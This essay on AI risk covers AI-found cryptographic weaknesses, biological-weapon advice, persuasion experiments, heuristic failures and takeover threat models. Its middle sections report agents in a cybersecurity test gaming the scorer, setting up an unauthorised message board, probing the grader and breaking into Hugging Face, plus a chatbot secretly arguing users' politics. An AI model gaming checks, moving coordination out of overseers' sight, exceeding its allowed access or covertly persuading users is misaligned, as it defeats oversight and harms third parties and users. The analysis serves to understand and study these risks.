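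In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find two new cryptographic attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

The discoveries announced on 5 December were more serious. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the public was in no immediate danger and the weaknesses do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist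 quantum computers.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms "currently in use" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the US government saw no immediate threat from AI to cryptography, but that its own National Security Agency (NSA) disagreed.

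This is strong evidence that AI can help find dangerous knowledge in a narrow field. Outsiders can't judge how much the models did by themselves, because the methods are secret. The models are also general-purpose, so the case doesn't show that a system trained only on mathematics would have succeeded, though the task doesn't seem to require knowledge of anything else.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, and most of it is about whether AI gives useful advice. RAND researchers reported in 2024 that teams planning a hypothetical attack using a language model and the internet did not produce plans that were significantly more workable than those of teams with only the internet. That result is now mostly of historical interest because the models dated from 2023. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule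 out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

Failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists, and Transformer treats the risk as obvious without offering measurements. An attacker with a plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which probably makes biological attacks less likely than computer attacks in any given year. But a biological attack could kill so many people that even a modest increase in the number of people able to carry one out would matter.

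### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI's ability to persuade more directly, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

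| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to an AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser.

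The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims in each conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

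This is an example of how a system can outperform experts without thinking more deeply than they do. Delivering many facts and arguments very quickly appears to be enough. That makes the result more worrying, because a persuader who doesn't care about accuracy loses little by making claims up.

But the effects faded. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on people's opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

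People in these experiments had agreed to talk about the chosen topic, whereas in daily life a chatbot has to wait for the topic to come up or risk annoying its users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on it.

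The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers gave another group one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In votes on a specific proposal, the campaign's effect amounts to 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the conversation's effect to 21 points.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had been in a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the targeted users still never encountered the subject. Lack of exposure can't fully explain the small effect, though. If the campaign affected only the other 60%, its average effect on them was about 0.057, less than a sixth of the effect of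 one open conversation. The chatbot had instructions to raise the subject only in passing, and a passing remark contains few of the claims that made the AI persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

Both studies are convincing, and together they suggest that persuasion is most dangerous where someone can get people into a long conversation. It is hard for a company to shift its users' politics unnoticed. Fraud is easier, because a fraudster needs only a few replies to millions of messages, and the victims only need to stay persuaded until they have paid.

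### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned from the agents' records.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. METR estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. On 8 July one agent concluded that it had no legitimate way to solve its task and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Other agents, which were supposed to be working separately, found the board. More than 50 posted on it within a few hours,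 and they soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it.

The agents could then have submitted their flags and stopped, but they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. They had read a paper about the test and wrongly inferred that an automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. Some deliberately ended their own runs early to collect information about the scorer for the others. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined in, and the most common motive in their written reasoning was to find out how the scorer worked. At least one agent described the activity as malicious and did not take part.

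Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to satisfy a scorer, and they attacked another company to do it. A mundane goal and access to the internet led to a crime that nobody wanted, which is the kind of harm the medicine example was meant to illustrate.

The investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of METR's report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). Their remit did not cover why training had produced such behaviour or the full extent of the damage. OpenAI has since said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI developers, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat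 on tasks.

The break-in is weaker evidence that a narrow system could do the same. The agents read a research paper, invented ways to communicate, divided up the work and recruited one another. A program that could only search for software flaws would have done none of this. The agents were not AGI by most definitions, but their range of abilities was part of what made them dangerous.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

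Agents on the message board may have cheated because others did. Greenblatt reports that one agent designed a way to get data out of Hugging Face and that hundreds of others were using it within hours, so methods can spread very quickly between agents. The incident doesn't show how many of these agents would have stayed honest without the others' example, because some had tasks with no honest solution and might have cheated anyway.

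Cheating would keep spreading if each cheat led to more than one other on average. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of honest agents start to cheat after they see another agent's cheat succeed. If three other agents see each cheat, it leads to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 more on average, and cheating would spread until most of the agents within reach had already seen it. With only two observers, the figure is 0.8, and each outbreak would die out. In a real network, the same agents often see several cheats, which would slow the spread. But a shared message board gives each cheat far more observers. With 1,200 readers, cheating could start to spread even if only one reader in 1,000 copied what it saw.

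Copying whatever has just worked is a shallow strategy, but a large group of agents can do a lot of damage with it. Copying would also weaken a common safety measure, having several agents check one another's work. If each of three checkers independently had a 2% chance of going along with a cheat, all three would do so about once in 125,000 cases. If they copied one another, the chance could be thousands of times higher.

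### Rules that fail without warning

Systems that rely on heuristics can also do harm in situations that their rules don't cover, and nothing in a heuristic shows where it stops being valid.

Suppose a system sorts inputs into two kinds, A and B, using one measurement x, and calculates the probability of A as 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). All its training examples had x between −2 and 2. At x = 2, the system gives A a probability of 98%. At x = 10, far outside the training data, it gives more than 99.9999%. The system is most confident where it has the least evidence, because the probability depends on how far x is from the border between A and B, not on how close it is to the training examples. Real networks are more complicated, but they can show the same overconfidence.

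A driverless taxi run by the company Cruise failed in this way in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Another car hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. Pulling over to clear the road is sensible after a minor side collision, so the taxi drove on for about 20 feet and dragged her with it. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise described the error in a recall notice for all 950 of its cars and changed the software.

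The rule about pulling over was reasonable, but the taxi's designers had probably never considered that a person might be trapped underneath. A human driver would have known that the woman had not disappeared. In a published 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that driving had looked easy for machine learning until the last 0.1% of conditions turned out to resist shallow techniques. A car that deals with 1,000 situations a day and fails in 0.1% of them would fail about once a day.

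A driverless taxi that fails can injure a few people. The damage could be much greater if thousands of organisations used copies of the same model, because the copies would all fail on the same unfamiliar input at the same time.

### Bottlenecks, defenders and institutions

The best-known case against expecting sudden disasters is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society. A new ability first has to become a product, and organisations then have to learn to use it. The process is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because customers and regulators demand evidence of safety. In a guide published later that year, they stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

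This explains well why useful AI spreads slowly, but it applies less to misuse. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital without the approval the hospital would need before letting an AI prescribe drugs. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2021. He expected laws and habits to keep narrow AI from having much effect on house building or medicine, but he did not think this made advanced AI any safer.

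Narayanan and Kapoor think it is better to stop misuse after the model has produced its output, for example with email filters, because a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons, where someone still has to obtain materials. These barriers help, but they are weakest against computer attacks, where everything from planning to damage can happen on a computer. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in can also happen without any human intending harm.

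They also argue that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the companies behind the August letter agreed, and said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. A defender can search its own software for weaknesses before releasing it, which an outside attacker can't do. But every organisation that uses the software has to install the repairs. If 10,000 organisations use a faulty program and 99% repair it in time, an attacker still has 100 targets, and these are likely to be places with little money for security, such as small hospitals.

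The cryptographic discoveries are the best recent example of defenders finding weaknesses before attackers do. Both companies told the US government before telling the public, and they have brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their own switch and advised them to build systems in which they can easily replace one algorithm with another. Much of the groundwork already existed because of the threat from quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in July by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it also broke the new algorithms.

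That outcome depended partly on luck. The replacement standards were ready, and the first people known to have found the weaknesses chose to report them. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. New encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The charity experiment is some evidence against this, since the AI raised about three times as much as professional canvassers. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice for a good cause, and the effect did not last. The prediction looks too confident about the limits of what AI can do in a conversation, but their broader point, that strong abilities often have modest effects in ordinary life, fits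 the basic income experiment very well.

### Theorem provers, new technology and takeover

Yudkowsky has a different reason for thinking that some narrow systems are fairly safe. In the 2021 exchange he said that almost any AI that became sufficiently superhuman at a task would be liable to generalise to taking over the world, but that a theorem prover would plausibly do so only at higher levels of ability. He thought it would help if the system combined memorised shallow patterns with a separate search program, but he did not call such a design safe in general.

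He thought science was more dangerous than mathematics for three reasons, which Ngo's transcript records:

- A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result.
- A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI doing science has to model that world.
- A scientist usually has to design experiments, which means planning actions for their consequences.

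An AI that only analysed data it had not helped collect would fall somewhere between mathematics and active science. Yudkowsky put systems that could invent something like nanotechnology at the far end of the scale. He asked why such a system would not also notice that the world contains humans, and added, "Why is it not noticing itself?"

This ranking is reasonable for the danger Yudkowsky had in mind, which is an AI that takes over. A theorem prover is much less likely to seize power than a system that designs new technology. But the ranking is a poor guide to misuse, because people could do serious damage with the results of a system that did only mathematics. For example, they could use it to break the codes that protect banks, even if the system had no information about banks.

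The kinds of harm differ in how much the AI has to do itself:

| Harm | What the AI must do | What people or circumstances supply |
|---|---|---|
| Computer attack or fraud | Find flaws or persuade people | Usually the intent and the choice of target |
| Biological attack | Give expert advice | Intent, materials and laboratory work |
| Accident in an unfamiliar situation | Act on a wrong classification | Authority to act without a check |
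| Permanent rule by a small group | Monitor a population and help to enforce orders | Political power and some loyal followers |
| Lasting takeover by AI | Plan in many fields and overcome resistance | Little or nothing |

Transformer accepts that loss of control depends on AGI. The Hugging Face break-in shows that this is too simple, since OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents for several days. A lasting takeover would be much harder, because people would respond by cutting off power, changing passwords and trying things that no training data contained. A system with fixed heuristics would eventually meet a response that they didn't cover. To stay in control, it would have to keep learning to solve new problems, which is close to the definition of generality that Yudkowsky used.

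This argument could fail in two ways. A narrow system might do irreversible damage before anyone could respond, as a drug with delayed effects would. People might also supply the general intelligence that the AI lacks, if a small group used AI to keep itself in power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, any of whom may refuse an order. The more of this work AI can do, the fewer people a dictator has to keep loyal. Such a regime could last a very long time even if none of its AI was general or had goals of its own.

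During the 2021 exchange, Nate Soares suggested that part of the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky was about "how useful will the 'shallow' stuff get before dangerous things happen". He suspected this would lead back to their dispute about whether progress is gradual. If shallow systems become very useful before dangerous ones appear, people will have time to study them, and perhaps to use them to make later systems safer. If they don't, the first very useful system may also be the first that could take over.

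Events since then only partly answer Soares's question. AI has become far more useful than it was in 2021, and the dangerous events so far have been break-ins and code-breaking discoveries, not a catastrophe. If today's systems are still shallow, shallow systems have advanced a great deal and people have had clear warnings. But if some systems have already acquired the deeper patterns Yudkowsky had in mind, the safe period Soares asked about may have ended without anyone noticing.
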